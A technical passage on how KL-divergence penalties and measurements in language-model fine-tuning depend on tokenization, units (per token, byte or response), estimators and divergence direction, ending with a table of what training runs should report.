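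Some guarantees require the token-sequence KL. *ARES* uses a KL budget to limit the expected length of a model's reasoning. If length is counted in tokens, capping the string KL doesn't limit it, because the policy could split the same text into more tokens.

### Nats per token, per byte and per answer

A 1,200-character answer might take 300 tokens with one model's tokenizer and 400 with another's. If each fine-tuned model has a KL of 15 nats per answer from its reference, the KL per token is 0.05 nats for the first model and 0.0375 for the second. The second model looks closer to its reference, though the total is the same. A limit of 0.05 nats per token would allow the first model 15 nats per answer and the second 20.

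The same arithmetic applies to penalties that divide the KL by the number of tokens. At the same β, the penalty for the same 15 nats is a quarter smaller for the model with 400 tokens.

Languages differ in the same way under a single tokenizer. If an answer takes 300 tokens in English and 600 in another language, a limit of 0.05 nats per token allows 15 nats in English and 30 in the other language. The limit is therefore loosest in the languages that the tokenizer splits into the most tokens.

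A limit on the total avoids this, but the allowance per token then depends on the length of the response. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 target of 6 nats allowed 0.25 nats per token over 24 tokens. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also sets a target of 6, but for responses of up to 512 tokens. At full length, that is 0.012 per token, about a twentieth of what Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

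The guide doesn't make clear whether its KL figures are averages per token or totals per response. It gives 3–8 as the typical "mean KL across tokens" and recommends targets of 4–8. For a 512-token response, the two readings differ by a factor of 512. If 3–8 is an average per token, the total is about 1,500 to 4,100 nats. If it is a total, the average is 0.006 to 0.016 nats per token.

Dividing the KL by the number of bytes makes the denominator independent of the tokenizer. If the 1,200-character answer is in plain English, it has 1,200 bytes, so 15 nats is 0.0125 nats per byte for both models. If the 15 nats include KL from segmentation, the per-byte figure does too.

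Bytes aren't a neutral unit across scripts either, because UTF-8 uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a Hindi letter. Total KL per answer is a fairer way to compare answers to the same questions in different languages.

The average KL per token over many responses depends on how it is computed. If one response has 10 nats over 100 tokens and another has 10 nats over 900, dividing the total KL by the total length gives 0.02 nats per token. Averaging the two responses' per-token rates gives 0.056, because the short response counts as much as the long one.

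### Do rare words draw a higher penalty?

Splitting a word into more tokens does not by itself raise its total KL penalty, even though the penalty is a sum over tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests otherwise, warning that rare words get a higher total penalty because tokenizers split them into more pieces.

*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives a real example of such a split, in which the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini breaks "antibiotics" into ant, ib, iot and ics. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the probability of this word at some point in a text, from 1% to 2%. The table shows two ways this could happen, with made-up probabilities.

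| Piece | Reference | Policy A | Log-ratio | Policy B | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ant | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.693 | 0.025 | 0.223 |
| ib | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.470 |
| iot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| ics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Whole word | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.02 | 0.693 |

The total is ln 2 in both cases, and would also be ln 2 if "antibiotics" were a single token. More generally, if both models write each text with only one tokenization, the summed KL equals the string KL by the chain rule, however many tokens the text has. The guide notes that the pieces after the first are largely deterministic, so they add almost nothing to the total.

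The warning seems to be based on the intuition that every token adds a similar amount to the penalty. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) makes this assumption explicitly, giving each token's log-ratio a typical size, so that longer stretches of text receive more of the penalty. This is reasonable for a long passage in which many tokens are real choices, but it fails for the pieces of one word.

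Rare words can still receive a higher penalty for other reasons. Fine-tuning may change their probabilities by larger factors. They also tend to have more competing tokenizations, so the policy and the reference model have more ways to split them differently. In that case the penalty comes from the change in the split, so a word that both models always split into the same four pieces receives no such penalty.

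The choice of estimator can make the KL estimate depend on the number of tokens, sometimes in the opposite direction. Tang and Munos describe an estimator that takes half the square of each token's log-ratio. It gives 0.24 for a single token with a log-ratio of ln 2, but a total of 0.06 if the same log-ratio is split equally across four tokens.

### What a run should report

Two runs' KL figures are comparable only if they measure the same quantity, which depends on several choices besides the tokenizer, including the direction of the divergence. Lambert's *Regularization* describes a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL between the original and fine-tuned models predicted how much the model forgot of earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. They measured KL(ρ‖π), averaged over the original model's outputs, whereas the usual penalty is KL(π‖ρ).

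Sampling settings also affect the KL. Ziegler and colleagues sharpened the reference model's distribution before training, using a temperature of 0.7 for the style tasks, and measured the KL from that sharper version. The same policy would have a different KL from the unmodified model.

Two runs with the same β may apply different penalties. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that a token-level loss ignores each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens.

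| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Total KL per response, in nats, with its direction | Per-token figures depend on the tokenizer |
| Average response length in tokens and in bytes | Lets readers convert between units |
| The reference model, and whether it changed during training | Some runs use an earlier checkpoint from the same training |
| Prompts, temperature and any cut-off for unlikely tokens | All of them change the distributions under comparison |
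| Whether the scored tokens are the sampled ones | Re-encoded text gives the canonical log-ratio, which can be negative |
| The estimator and the number of responses | Some estimators are biased or very noisy |
| β or the target, and whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss | The same β can produce different policies |
| The share of canonical responses from each model | A large change suggests segmentation |
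| String KL on a sample of responses, if that share has changed | Separates changes in the text from changes in the split |
| For best-of-n, the value of n and whether the KL comes from the formula | The formula is only an upper bound |

Most of this takes no extra work to report, because the information is already in the training code. For the 350-word example, the main entry could read: "KL(π‖ρ) = 10.0 nats per response, from sampled tokens at temperature 1; average length 700 tokens or 2,400 bytes; string KL 8.0 nats, from 400 responses."
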